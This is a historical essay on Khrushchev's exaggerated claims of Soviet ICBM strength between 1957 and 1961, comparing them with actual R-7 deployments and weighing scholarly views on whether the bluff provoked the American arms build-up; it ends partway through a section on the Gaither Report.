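# The Soviet missile bluff, and when exaggerating strength provokes an arms race

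## Soviet missile claims and the missiles behind them, 1957–1961

Between 1957 and 1961, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly claimed in public that his country had many long-range nuclear missiles, when it had almost none. Many Americans believed in or predicted a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that could reach the United States. During those years and the ones that followed, the United States built a far larger missile force than the Soviet Union did.

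Historians still disagree about how much the Soviet claims contributed to that outcome. Khrushchev's claims are a well-known example of a bluff, in which one side deliberately exaggerates its strength to change what a rival does. A bluff can deter the rival from acting by making it expect to lose more than it gains. It can also lead the rival to build more weapons, or to attack before the supposed strength grows. When each of these happens still matters after the Cold War, because governments and companies now make claims about artificial intelligence that outsiders find hard to check, and AI agents can signal strength to one another.

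### Missiles, distance and the first strike

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead between the Soviet Union and the United States. "Ballistic" means that the engines burn only for the first few minutes, after which the warhead coasts through space and falls on its target about half an hour after launch. The first Soviet ICBM was the R-7, which NATO called the SS-6.

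Until then distance had protected Americans. *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* (Mihalka, 1982) describes how the United States in the mid-1950s could use its bombers and overseas bases to strike deep inside the Soviet Union without being hit itself. A Soviet bomber would need hours to reach America, and defenders could hope to see it coming and shoot it down, but they had no way to shoot down an ICBM. In November 1957 Khrushchev told the American journalist Henry Shapiro that anti-aircraft fire could once stop a bomber but "there is no stopping the intercontinental ballistic missile".

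The missile's speed also raised the fear of a first strike, a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can be used. Bombers parked on known airfields are vulnerable to a weapon that arrives with little warning. A country can deter even a much stronger rival if it has a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate. Without one, it has a reason to fire early in a crisis, and its rival has a reason to hit it first.

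The number of Soviet ICBMs mattered a great deal. A handful could destroy American cities, but only a large force had a chance of also destroying the American bombers and leaving the United States unable to retaliate.

### What Khrushchev claimed

The Soviet Union had already exaggerated its bomber strength at an air display in 1955, but its missile claims went further and lasted longer. They began close to the truth. On 27 August 1957 newspapers carried a report from TASS, the Soviet news agency, that the country had tested an ICBM. The missile, the R-7, had the range but was not yet a usable weapon. *Soviet SS-6 SAPWOOD (R-7) ICBM Locations*, a compilation on an enthusiasts' website, gives useful dates, though it puts the 1957 flights at the wrong launch site. According to it, the R-7 first reached its target area on 21 August, on its fourth launch, but the warhead broke up in the atmosphere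 on the way down. It dates the first fully successful flight, with a prototype of the standard warhead, to 29 March 1958.

On 4 October 1957 an R-7 rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. A rocket that could do this could also carry a heavy payload to another continent, and Khrushchev made sure people saw the connection. He told interviewers that launching a satellite only required replacing an ICBM's warhead with instruments. Mihalka quotes him as saying after the launch, "We now have all the rockets we need". In November he told the newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst Jr. that the Soviet Union possessed "the absolute weapon" and could put up ten or twenty satellites the next day if necessary. Time's *Shooting Match* reported that he also proposed a peaceful rocket contest, like a rifle-shooting match, for any American who doubted him. The Soviet Union had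 no ICBM on combat duty then and would have none for another two years.

*Khrushchev on Nuclear Strategy*, a study that the CIA analysts Gallagher and Southard finished in January 1960, is the best collection of these statements. It includes a good deal of restraint as well as boasting. Through much of 1958 Khrushchev was fairly modest, telling one American visitor that the Soviet Union had kept up in the arms race and was "in some ways" ahead. The columnist Walter Lippmann, who interviewed him that October, came away thinking that Khrushchev trusted his shorter-range missiles to dominate Europe. Lippmann heard nothing to suggest that long-range missiles had broken the stalemate with the United States, or were about to.

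In November 1958 Khrushchev's claims shifted to missile production. Mihalka points out that intelligence analysts give much more weight to claims about production than to general talk of strength. A tested missile may be one of a few prototypes, whereas a production line implies a growing force. On 27 January 1959 Khrushchev told the Communist Party's 21st congress that ICBM production had started, according to The Press' *Production Of Rockets* (1959). Closing the congress on 5 February, he said that it was no mere figure of speech "when we say we have organized serial production of intercontinental ballistic rockets". Serial production means manufacture in standard runs. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, reinforced the claim at the same congress by thanking those who had equipped the armed forces with such missiles.

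Khrushchev justified the claim in the February speech as a guard against preventive attack, an attack made now because the rival is expected to be stronger later. American generals and officials were saying that the Soviet Union still had few ICBMs, and he argued that a state that thinks its adversary cannot hit its territory may be tempted to start a war while that lasts. This may have been a rationalisation, but it was at least coherent, and a country with no operational ICBMs had some cause to worry about such an attack.

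The claim of "serial production" also had some basis. An aviation factory in Kuibyshev built the R-7A, the improved version of the missile, according to Astronautix's *R-7A 8K74*. But no combat launch site was ready at the time of the speech, and Soviet crews first fired a serially produced missile from one in July 1960, about seventeen months later.

Khrushchev sometimes revealed more in private. In June 1959 he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the Soviet Union spent 30 billion rubles on ballistic missiles, it could in five or six years destroy every industrial centre in the United States and Europe. "I am talking about potentialities," he added. He was describing a force the Soviet Union could buy, which implies that it did not yet have one. Gallagher and Southard concluded from the conversation that Khrushchev was not thinking of rushing to gain an early lead.

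Five months later Khrushchev said publicly that the purchase was complete. In November 1959, when the Soviet Union still had no ICBM on combat duty, he boasted, according to Mihalka, that the country had "stockpiled so many rockets" and so many warheads that, if attacked, it would wipe all its probable opponents from the face of the earth.

Khrushchev made the longest and most detailed claims on 14 January 1960, in a report to the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature. He said that the country was several years ahead of others in creating and mass-producing ICBMs, and that it could wipe any attacker "off the face of the earth". He also said that it was siting its launchers with duplicates and triplicates, so that reserve positions could still fire if an enemy destroyed some of them. In effect, he was claiming a second-strike capability. The actual ICBM force that day was one launch pad,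 which had been ready for about a month at most. The Soviet government formally accepted the R-7 into service six days after the speech.

Khrushchev also used the missile claims in the January report to argue for a large cut in the armed forces, telling the deputies that missile firepower would more than make up for it. He said that the United States aimed to catch up in rocket production within five years and might eventually draw even. He therefore knew that the Americans were building in response to a supposed Soviet lead, but he answered only that the Soviet Union would not sit with its arms folded meanwhile.

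Soviet spokesmen continued in the same style for some months. When Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, offered figures for the Soviet force, a Soviet commentary replied, "How many rockets do we have? Enough!" Malinovsky maintained that launch positions were much easier to hide than airfields. Mihalka sees a partial retreat after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, with Khrushchev talking more about air defence and the catastrophe that war would bring to both sides. But Khrushchev still claimed superiority in ICBMs, and did so again at the United Nations that autumn.

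Khrushchev's best-known line, often quoted as a claim that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", comes from that visit, though some writers place it loosely in the period after Sputnik. Time's *The Thunderer Departs* quotes it from a speech on disarmament to the UN General Assembly, in which he said that rockets were now in mass delivery, "like sausages that come out of an automatic machine". The blog This Day in the 60s, in *October 11, 1960* (2006), dates the speech to 11 October 1960, and an archive card for a UN film, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (1960), lists Khrushchev speaking on disarmament at that day's plenary meeting. He may have used the image on other occasions too, and the English wording is an interpreter's. At the time of the speech, the Soviet Union had two ICBM launch pads in service at its only operational base.

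These memorable lines give a distorted idea of how Khrushchev usually spoke. In September 1959 the CIA sent Vice President Richard Nixon a selection of Khrushchev's threats, and *Letter to the Vice President from C. P. Cabell* (1959) listed the explicit ones under "Atypically Harsh Statements". It noted that most Soviet talk of strength stayed general and that Soviet propaganda never portrayed the United States as militarily weak. Gallagher and Southard likewise concluded that Khrushchev had not claimed a decisive advantage that would guarantee victory in a general war with acceptable losses. In the thirty-odd statements they collected, he spoke of "enough" missiles or "serial production" but never gave a number of ICBMs.

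### The missiles that existed

The only operational ICBM base was Plesetsk, in the northern forest. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Launch facilities for R-7-based rockets in Plesetsk*, builders officially completed the first pad there on 15 December 1959. Sources date its entry into combat duty anywhere from that day to January 1960. The second pad followed in April 1960. The third and fourth entered service together in July 1961, and construction for the R-7 at Plesetsk then stopped.

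Published totals for the force run from two to six. Force estimates normally count launchers, meaning pads or silos from which a missile can be fired, and the number of missiles produced can differ from that. Most of the disagreement goes away once one asks what each writer is counting, and when:

- Greg Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, gives two ICBMs deployed by the end of 1960. This matches the two Plesetsk pads in service by then.
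- Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, gives "only four" deployed ICBMs and no exact date. Plesetsk had four pads from July 1961.
- *Soviet SS-6 SAPWOOD (R-7) ICBM Locations* lists five launchers: the four at Plesetsk and one at Tyuratam, the test range in Kazakhstan that later became Baikonur.
- RussianSpaceWeb and the Federation of American Scientists count six launch facilities, because they include both pads at Tyuratam. The older of these, from which Yuri Gagarin flew into space, had no equipment for combat duty according to the enthusiasts' compilation.

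Khrushchev's son Sergei, an engineer in the Soviet rocket programme, also recalled six in an interview with the National Park Service, but he was speaking of missiles in Kennedy's time and hedged with "I think". A fair summary is that the Soviet Union had four launchers at an operational base by the summer of 1961, or five or six counting the test range. It could perhaps have fired more missiles than that, because a surviving pad could be reloaded after some hours.

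Even after American intelligence lowered its estimates of Soviet strength to a more realistic level, they were still somewhat too high. In September 1961 the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agreed judgement of the US intelligence agencies, put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. The first American ICBM, the Atlas D, had become operational in September 1959, before the first Plesetsk pad was ready. Thielmann concludes that the United States never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

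### Why the R-7 stayed rare

The R-7 was a very good space rocket, and its descendants still fly, but as a weapon it had problems that more money would not have fixed.

Many of these problems came from the missile's size. The R-7A weighed about 273 tonnes at launch, stood some 28 metres tall and needed an enormous pad. The builders of the first pad at Plesetsk used experience from Tyuratam to save 800,000 tons of earth-moving and 14,000 cubic metres of concrete, which gives some idea of how much work the Tyuratam pad had taken. Each base also needed a railway, because the missile travelled to the pad on a rail carriage that raised it upright. CIA analysts who studied photographs of Plesetsk described a spur running to the complex from the main Vologda–Arkhangelsk line (CIA, 1964). The missile's range limited the choice of sites further. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's page *Plesetsk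 Cosmodrome*, this remote forest was one of the few parts of the country from which the R-7 could hit targets in the United States.

The R-7 burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which boils at about minus 183 degrees Celsius and evaporates steadily from the tanks, so crews could not fuel the missile in advance and leave it standing by. They had to bring it out, erect it and load the oxygen when the order came. This took between two and twelve hours. The Federation of American Scientists gives a reaction time of about ten. Once fuelled, the missile could stay ready for no more than eight hours. The designers' next attempt, the smaller R-9, also used liquid oxygen, and according to RussianSpaceWeb it was less suited to long-term storage than missiles whose propellants keep at ordinary temperatures.

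Together, these limits made the R-7 nearly useless for a second strike. It stood in the open on a few fixed pads and needed hours of work before it could fly, so a surprise attack would probably have caught every one on the ground. The Soviet Union could have relied on the R-7 only by striking first, and four to six launchers were far too few for a first strike against American forces.

In memoirs that Time published, Khrushchev recalled that conversations with the R-7's designer, Sergei Korolev, made him worry that an enemy might destroy the missile before it could launch. The pad looked like "a huge tabletop", he said, and reconnaissance planes or satellites could easily find it. Malinovsky had been telling the public the opposite. Khrushchev, who had worked as a coal miner and supervised the building of the Moscow Metro, suggested putting missiles in covered shafts. Later ICBMs were normally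 kept in such shafts, but the R-7 was too big for them.

Soviet planners picked several other sites for the R-7 but never developed them. One explanation, from the September 1961 estimate, is that Soviet leaders probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a small force of this cumbersome first model and press on with a smaller successor. The date is an inference from American observation of tests and construction, not from Soviet documents. If it is right, Khrushchev began advertising ICBM production at about the time his government chose not to deploy the existing missile in large numbers.

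### The missiles aimed at Europe

The Soviet Union did have a large force of shorter-range missiles, which could not reach America. The same estimate put this force at 250 to 300 operational launchers for missiles with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles (about 1,300 and 2,000 kilometres). Most stood in a belt from the Baltic to southern Ukraine, within reach of NATO targets from Norway to Turkey. The evidence for this force was good, because American intelligence had firmly identified about 50 fixed sites with some 200 pads.

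Khrushchev's threats to Europe should be considered separately from his threats to the United States. He said in October 1958 that Soviet missiles could wipe out Turkey in fifteen minutes, and in June 1959 that they could destroy West Germany in ten. The construction programme in the west had been running for about three years by September 1961, so he may have made the earliest of these threats before the necessary missiles were in place, but by 1961 he could have carried them out.

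The American agencies concluded that Soviet talk of greatly enhanced striking power rested mainly on this European force. Some later writers went further and argued that Khrushchev had simply been publicizing that force, which would mean there was little deception. Mihalka rejects that reading because the speeches clearly emphasize intercontinental rockets. The texts support him, since the phrase "serial production of intercontinental ballistic rockets" cannot describe medium-range missiles. Still, the European force must have made the bluff easier to believe, because a government that had built hundreds of medium-range launchers could plausibly have built a hundred intercontinental ones.

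### Timeline to October 1961

The right-hand column counts launchers in service at Plesetsk and leaves out the test range at Tyuratam.

| Date | Event | ICBM launchers at Plesetsk |
|---|---|---|
| August 1957 | TASS announces an ICBM test | 0 |
| October 1957 | Sputnik; Khrushchev then claims "all the rockets we need" | 0 |
| November 1958 | Khrushchev begins to claim ICBM production | 0 |
| February 1959 | "Serial production" speech at the party congress | 0 |
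| September 1959 | First American ICBM, the Atlas D, becomes operational | 0 |
| November 1959 | Khrushchev claims a stockpile able to wipe out all opponents | 0 |
| January 1960 | Report to the Supreme Soviet; the R-7 formally enters service | 1 |
| April 1960 | Second pad goes on duty | 2 |
| October 1960 | "Like sausages" speech at the United Nations | 2 |
| July 1961 | Third and fourth pads go on duty | 4 |
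| September 1961 | US intelligence cuts its estimate to 10–25 launchers | 4 |
| October 1961 | US officials publicly reject the idea of Soviet missile superiority | 4 |

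## Was Khrushchev's bluff a miscalculation or a sound gamble?

By October 1961 the Soviet Union had four launch pads at Plesetsk, and the United States was building missiles much faster. That outcome makes Khrushchev's bluff look like a mistake. But he began bluffing from a very weak position, and the attack he said he feared never came.

Some analysts think Khrushchev tried to get the political benefits of a large missile force without paying for one, and provoked a response he could not match. Others think the bluff gave a weaker state several years of time and safety very cheaply.

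### The rewards of a force he did not have

Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush made the fullest case for miscalculation in *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1965), which came out as a book in 1966. Both studied Soviet policy at RAND, a research organisation that did much of its work for the US Air Force.

Horelick and Rush argue that nuclear weapons affect peacetime politics through beliefs about the balance of forces, because no government can find out in advance how a nuclear war would go. A government deciding whether to resist a demand relies on its own view of the balance. It also has to guess what its rival believes, since a rival that thinks itself ahead may push harder, and what its allies believe, since they may lose their nerve. *Some Inadequate Nuclear War Assumptions* (Quigley, 1966), a hostile review of their book, quotes them calling all this "a highly subjective undertaking".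 If they are right, a government can get some of the benefit of missiles by changing what others believe, without the expense of building them.

Khrushchev built up his claims gradually, from a tested missile to production and then to a stockpile. The test was real, and anyone who accepted it would find production plausible. Mihalka, who takes much of his evidence from Horelick and Rush, explains this approach by citing Ladislav Bittman, a former head of the Czechoslovak disinformation section. According to Bittman, an experienced opponent will not trust false information until he has confirmed much of what comes with it.

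Soviet spokesmen also avoided numbers. When Americans said in 1959 that the Soviet Union had few ICBMs, Khrushchev replied that it was better to count the money in your own pocket than in the other fellow's. A later Soviet commentary compared American attempts to count rockets to "counting crows on the fence". An analyst with good photographs can refute a specific figure much more easily than a claim to have "enough" missiles. Vagueness also let frightened listeners imagine a figure, which might be higher than any Khrushchev would have dared to state.

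Western alarm then lent credibility to Soviet claims. *The Soviet Strategic Interest in Limited Disarmament* (Halpern, 1964), a CIA staff study, quotes Khrushchev in July 1961 citing Western leaders as evidence that the two camps were now equal in military power, and arguing that "with equal strength, there must be equal rights". In 1962, months after American officials had publicly rejected the idea of Soviet superiority, Malinovsky and Khrushchev were still citing an admission of equality by President Kennedy. Neutral governments probably found American worry more convincing than Soviet boasts, though the boasts may have caused some of that worry.

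According to Horelick and Rush, the policy failed because the actual military balance still mattered when Moscow pressed a demand. War was unacceptable to the Soviet leaders, so they could make threats but could not take even a first step that might lead to war. Meanwhile, their claims had given the United States a reason to build more missiles, and as the richer country it was likely to win that competition.

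Halpern had come to a similar view a year earlier. He listed deceptive missile claims among several cheap substitutes Moscow had tried for a crash ICBM programme. Others included publicising space flights and holding Western Europe hostage with shorter-range missiles. None produced the political changes Khrushchev wanted, and in 1961 the United States widened its lead.

### Mihalka's test

According to Mihalka, a bluff of this kind must achieve its short-term aim and also prevent a response that defeats the policy in the long run. He cites Nazi Germany as a government that understood this. In the late 1930s, German officials realised that inflated figures for their forces in the British press were pushing Britain to rearm, so they started a new deception, which suggested that German rearmament would only match the current British programme.

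The Soviet government had once made a similar correction itself. At the 1955 air display, 29 heavy bombers flew past the reviewing stand, though by later estimates only ten were operational. When General Nathan Twining, the US Air Force chief of staff, visited the next year, his hosts showed him seven heavy bombers, an obsolescent engine plant and a factory for transport aircraft. When a visitor asked why there were so few bombers, Marshal Zhukov answered that "we are a peaceful people" who did not want to boast of offensive weapons. Mihalka interprets the visit as an attempt to lower American estimates of the Soviet bomber force.

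If he is right, Soviet leaders knew by 1956 that exaggerating their strength could lead a rival to arm. They then went on exaggerating their missile strength for more than three years, which makes the charge of miscalculation harder to rebut. But he infers the purpose of the visit from what the visitors saw, and he concedes that very little direct evidence of Soviet deception planning has emerged.

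Mihalka also proposes a pattern for Soviet policy from 1955 to 1981: "when weak, feigning strength; when strong, feigning parity." The first half describes Khrushchev's missile claims, and the second concerns later years, when the Soviet force was very large (more than 1,400 ICBM launchers by 1970). The pattern is a little too simple, since Soviet leaders also feigned parity when they were weak, perhaps because it was easier to believe. In February 1959, with no ICBM on duty, they claimed only "no less force" than the United States, and they returned to claiming equality in 1961 and 1962.

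American reconnaissance flights found no dummy ICBMs, even though Soviet military writers stressed the value of dummy installations and, according to Bittman, the Czechoslovak general staff built fake missile ramps in 1963 to mislead NATO. This suggests that nobody planned the missile bluff as a full military deception. Mihalka suggests that Soviet planners underrated American photography, or that the leadership's claims never reached the people who would have built the dummies. Either way, the first good set of photographs could refute Khrushchev's claims.

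### The gamble as it looked from Moscow

Sergei Khrushchev tells the story from his father's side in *The Cold War Through the Looking Glass* (1999). He counts 426 Soviet nuclear warheads in 1956 and puts the American advantage that year at nearly eleven to one. The only ballistic missile then in Soviet production, the R-5M, could not reach the United States.

Nikita Khrushchev feared, according to his son, that the Americans would discover how much weaker the Soviet Union was. At the Geneva summit of 1955, President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", a scheme under which each side would let the other fly over its territory as a guard against surprise attack. Khrushchev refused because, his son says, the flights would have revealed this weakness and might have prompted a preventive strike. He opposed inspection for the same reason in later years, and tried to restrain the West with what his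 son calls "bluff and intimidation". In England in April 1956, he asked his hosts whether they knew how many warheads it would take to destroy their island. When nobody answered, he cheerfully told them the number.

The other half of this case is the cost of matching the American forces. "You'll leave the country stark naked!" Khrushchev told his generals. Stalin had left him armed forces of 5.4 million, while in the cities ten members of a family might share one small room. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Sergei Khrushchev* (1996), Khrushchev's son put Soviet national output at a fifth of America's and said that his father saw military strength as the only available route to recognition as a great power. But matching the Americans weapon for weapon would have left nothing for housing and farming.

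He therefore decided to compete in only a few kinds of weapons. The navy wanted about 130 billion rubles over ten years for an ocean-going surface fleet. Khrushchev asked its commander, Admiral Kuznetsov, whether he could defeat the Americans at sea if he already had all those ships. Kuznetsov said no, and Khrushchev stopped the programme, keeping mainly submarines and coastal defences. He also kept long-range bombers to a minimum.

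The troop cuts Khrushchev announced in January 1960 followed the same reasoning. He planned to release 1.2 million men, about a third of the armed forces. This was the most direct use of the bluff as a substitute for spending, because most of the missiles that were supposed to replace the soldiers did not exist. He saved only part of what he had planned, because he suspended the cuts in July 1961 as the Berlin crisis worsened.

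Waiting for a better missile also made sense. The R-7 was so exposed that another hundred launch pads would have been easy targets for the Americans. Cost was probably not the main obstacle, since the 30 billion rubles that Khrushchev mentioned to Harriman as the price of a decisive missile force was less than a quarter of what the admirals had wanted for ships. He needed time to develop a missile worth buying. Zubok (1993), in *Khrushchev and the Berlin Crisis (1958-1962)*, dates the first successful test of an advanced Soviet ICBM to February 1961. Only eight months later, before the new missile could replace the ones Khrushchev had pretended to have, American officials began to publicly refute the missile gap.

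Thielmann's article for the Arms Control Association quotes Khrushchev explaining the policy to his son. The number of missiles "wasn't so important", Khrushchev said. "The important thing was that Americans believed in our power."

The budget decisions make this a strong case, because they really happened and they fit a leader who wanted to spend less on arms. The claim that the bluff made the Soviet Union safer is weaker. Eisenhower's government had formally rejected preventive war by early 1955, so there may have been no attack to deter, although Khrushchev could not be sure of that. Secrecy could also have provided much of the protection, since a state that refuses inspection and says little about its missiles leaves a rival uncertain without alarming the rival's press every month.

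Fear of attack also fits badly with Khrushchev's decision to start a crisis with the United States over Berlin in November 1958.

### The Berlin ultimatum

West Berlin lay deep inside communist East Germany, with American, British and French troops stationed there. Many skilled East Germans were leaving for the West through the city, and the Western powers refused to recognise the East German state.

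Khrushchev's main attempt to turn an image of strength into concessions was over Berlin. On 10 November 1958 he announced that he would hand Soviet control functions in the city to East Germany. On 27 November he gave the Western powers six months to make progress toward a German peace treaty and to turn West Berlin into a demilitarised "free city". Otherwise he would sign a separate treaty with East Germany and let it control the routes into Berlin. Western governments would then have to either deal with a state they did not recognise or use force.

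*Khrushchev's November 1958 Berlin Ultimatum*, by Selvage, contains Polish minutes of what Khrushchev told the Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, on the day of the speech. "War will not result from it," he said. He told Gomułka that five years earlier the Soviet Union had lacked the hydrogen bomb and could not reach America, but now "our missiles can hit them directly". The first ICBM pad at Plesetsk was still thirteen months from completion. So Khrushchev told a close ally in private much the same thing he was telling the world. He may have been deceiving Gomułka too, or he may have persuaded himself that a tested missile was as good as a deployed one.

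Much of the conversation was about Europe, however. Khrushchev said that "several bombs will suffice" for West Germany, England and France, and that threat was much closer to the truth. American cities mattered to the argument because the United States would have to decide whether to fight for Berlin.

Khrushchev was confident partly because he misread the Suez crisis of November 1956. Moscow had hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France, and the two countries stopped their invasion of Egypt soon afterwards. The Hudson Institute points out that American pressure brought about the ceasefire and that the relevant Soviet missiles were not on combat duty, but Khrushchev believed that his threat had worked. Leaders who bluff seldom learn why the other side gave in, so they can mistake a coincidence for evidence that bluffing works.

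The ultimatum was also partly a reply to Western arming. George and Smoke (1974), in *The Berlin Deadline Crisis, 1958-1959*, describe a NATO plan of December 1957 to put intermediate-range missiles in Europe, with the warheads under American control, as one answer to the new Soviet rockets. By the autumn of 1958, nuclear-armed missiles were about to arrive on West German soil for the first time, one of the things Khrushchev most wanted to prevent. Most of his claims about ICBM production came later, so the NATO plan was more a response to the real test and Sputnik than to the bluff. But Khrushchev raised his claims even after he had seen a display of rocket strength bring enemy missiles nearer.

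The ultimatum worked quite well in its first few months. In February 1959 the Western powers proposed a meeting of foreign ministers, which opened in Geneva on 11 May, before the deadline. Both German states attended as observers. Hope Harrison, who wrote an introduction to the Soviet records of Khrushchev's talks with the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, concludes that Khrushchev had achieved two major objectives in under six months: negotiations about Berlin and de facto recognition of East Germany. Khrushchev told Ulbricht in June that the prospect of a separate treaty was a "Damocles' sword" to hold over the West. His colleague Anastas Mikoyan added that the Western powers had earlier refused to talk about Berlin at all.

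Partly by luck, Khrushchev also got a visit to the United States, which he valued more than the Geneva talks. Eisenhower had meant to invite him only if the talks made significant progress, but the invitation went out on 11 July without that condition, apparently because of a misunderstanding among American officials.

Khrushchev did not get his main demands. The Western powers signed no peace treaty, kept their troops in Berlin and gave East Germany no legal recognition. He withdrew and renewed his deadline twice before dropping it in October 1961. By then East Germany had closed the border and begun building the Berlin Wall, which stopped its loss of people without any concession from the West.

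It is hard to say how much the missile claims contributed even to the early gains. The threat Khrushchev described to Ulbricht was the separate treaty, which worked because Soviet and East German forces could cut the roads to Berlin without launching a missile. The supposed ICBMs may have made Western leaders warier of answering with force, and they certainly helped to make Khrushchev bolder. He told Ulbricht that the more the West knew of a "balance" in atomic weapons and rockets, the better it was for the Soviet side.

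Halpern assessed the decade more broadly. Soviet power, though inferior, was enough to discourage the West from intervening in the Hungarian uprising of 1956 or pulling down the Wall in 1961. However, it did not keep American nuclear weapons out of Europe or force a Berlin settlement. This record favours the gamble as a way to protect what Moscow already held, but counts heavily against it as a way to extract concessions from the West. Even the defensive successes may not have required a bluff, since the Soviet Union had a real army in Eastern Europe.

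### Rivals, allies and the public at home

Khrushchev was speaking to more people than the Americans, and some of his claims look more sensible once the other listeners come in.

In June 1957 a group of senior colleagues tried to remove Khrushchev. One of them, the former foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov, argued that Khrushchev's concessions to the West had led nowhere. Before the attempt, Molotov had his aides search Lenin's writings for a line saying that naivety in politics is worse than a crime. Zubok reports this from Oleg Troyanovsky, who later became Khrushchev's aide and believed that Khrushchev had the episode in mind as he planned the Berlin showdown. Because Khrushchev faced such critics and also wanted to cut the army, he had good reason to sound strong in public.

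China put similar pressure on him. In August 1958 Mao Zedong's government, without warning Moscow, began preparing to seize islands held by the Chinese Nationalists, risking a war between Khrushchev's main ally and the United States. Khrushchev worked to restrain Mao, and Zubok argues that he then had to look decisive in Europe. The smaller allies wanted reassurance instead. At the meeting of 10 November the Polish deputy premier, Stefan Ignar, said that the Berlin policy was right "as long as you say that it will not cause a war". Talk of missiles that could hit America made that promise easier to believe.

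Status also mattered. Aleksei Adzhubei, Khrushchev's son-in-law, said in an interview held by the National Security Archive that Khrushchev constantly felt the country should become a superpower "just like America", and saw its lead in heavy missiles and space flight as the chance to do so. ChinaTalk's *Inside the Soviet Cold War Machine*, an interview with the historian Sergey Radchenko about his recent book, also presents global prestige as the overwhelming preoccupation of Cold War leaders. For Soviet citizens still short of meat and housing, a story of world leadership in rockets had some value regardless of how Washington interpreted it.

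A boast that impressed Beijing or silenced Molotov's friends also appeared in American newspapers. Khrushchev tried to get around this problem with private messages. According to Zubok, soon after the ultimatum a KGB officer in Washington named Yuri Gvozdev passed Vice President Nixon a note that began "Don't worry about Berlin" and promised that there would be no war over it. In January 1959 Mikoyan told Eisenhower much the same in person. Such messages made a war by mistake less likely, but the Americans also learned from them that they could safely refuse Khrushchev's demands.

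### Quigley's objection and the Soviet archives

Carroll Quigley, a historian at Georgetown University, thought the whole case for miscalculation rested on the wrong kind of evidence. He complained that Horelick and Rush claimed to examine Soviet foreign policy but studied almost entirely what Soviet leaders said, rather than what they did or tried to do. He added that every government exaggerates its strength where it is weak. In the same years, he wrote, the United States made equally extreme claims about how well its bombers could penetrate Soviet defences and how well NATO's outnumbered armies could resist an attack.

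His best point is that the Soviet economy could hardly meet any of the demands on it, which came from farming, housing, the conventional forces, the space programme, restive satellite states and China. Horelick and Rush, he wrote, treated the Soviet leaders as if they freely controlled a powerful machine. Sergei Khrushchev's account of the fleet and the housing programme, published 33 years later, supports his point about the economy. A leader with so many claims on his budget may bluff because every alternative is worse.

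The complaint about words and deeds is less convincing. Horelick and Rush could identify a bluff only by comparing the speeches with the small number of missiles deployed, so they did consider deeds. Quigley also argued that nuclear stalemate had made superiority and inferiority nearly meaningless, so that local conditions decided each crisis. For Berlin, he cited the Western airlift that defeated the Soviet blockade of 1948 and 1949. But the blockade ended before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Since there was no nuclear stalemate then, we can learn little from the airlift about a crisis that began in 1958.

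Soviet archives, which began to open after 1991, suggest that the policy was less of a strategy than either side had supposed. Zubok found that the Berlin ultimatum was "ninety percent improvisation". The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, did not have draft peace treaties ready until Christmas Eve, nearly a month after the ultimatum, and he said that the Western powers would obviously reject them. According to Quigley, Horelick and Rush had called the missile deception a conspiracy, a word that suggests far more planning.

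Later researchers have mostly supported Horelick and Rush on Khrushchev's confidence in bluffing. A historian who had seen Soviet minutes told HistoryNet that Khrushchev knew he was far inferior in strategic power and believed that "the calculated use of bluff" could still get Moscow its way. The Hudson Institute quotes his metaphor for the method: "If we don't have a meniscus, we let the enemy live peacefully." A meniscus is the curve of liquid that stands above the rim of an overfull glass without spilling. Khrushchev was less sure of the Americans than he sounded. An article in War on the Rocks describes him reasoning that they would not risk a suicidal war over Berlin, then worrying that they might, because America was "the most dangerous" of the Western countries.

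The records are less clear about why he stopped. On 25 July 1961 President Kennedy announced military preparations and made clear the United States would fight for West Berlin. In early August Khrushchev told a meeting of communist leaders that America was "a barely governed state" in which Kennedy had little influence over policy, and that war was therefore possible. He spoke almost fondly of Eisenhower's late secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, who would go to the brink but never over it. Zubok notes Khrushchev did not mention the nuclear balance, and concludes that he feared an accidental war more than American superiority. If so, Horelick and Rush were wrong to blame the Berlin failure simply on Soviet inferiority.

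But Khrushchev had strong reasons to keep quiet about the balance at that meeting. His audience included the Chinese ambassador, whose government already thought him timid, and East European leaders whom he had told for three years that Soviet missiles had changed everything. He could blame his caution on an unstable American president without admitting how few ICBMs he had.

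## The view that Americans alarmed themselves

The dates fit badly with the idea that Khrushchev's claims made Americans fear a missile gap. He began claiming that the Soviet Union was producing ICBMs in November 1958. By then, a presidential panel had urged the United States to build over seven times as many ICBMs as it planned, the CIA had forecast a Soviet force of 500, and Senator John F. Kennedy had warned the Senate of a "missile gap".

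Some historians think Americans created the missile gap scare themselves. The Air Force, missile manufacturers, newspaper columnists and the Democratic Party all stood to benefit from the belief that the Soviets were ahead. On this view, they would have claimed a Soviet lead whatever Khrushchev said, and his speeches only gave them quotations to support it.

### The Gaither Report

In April 1957 the National Security Council, the president's senior advisers on defence and foreign policy, commissioned a study of civil defence, including fallout shelters. The panel, first led by H. Rowan Gaither, soon widened its study to ask whether the United States could deter an attack at all. It reported on 7 November, five weeks after Sputnik. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production printed the text in *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976).

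The panel worried most that Soviet missiles would catch the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, on the ground. It thought this threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960. It wanted 600 ICBMs instead of the planned 80, 240 intermediate-range missiles instead of 60, and fallout shelters for the whole population. The full programme would have cost about $44 billion over five years, on top of a defence budget of $38 billion a year.

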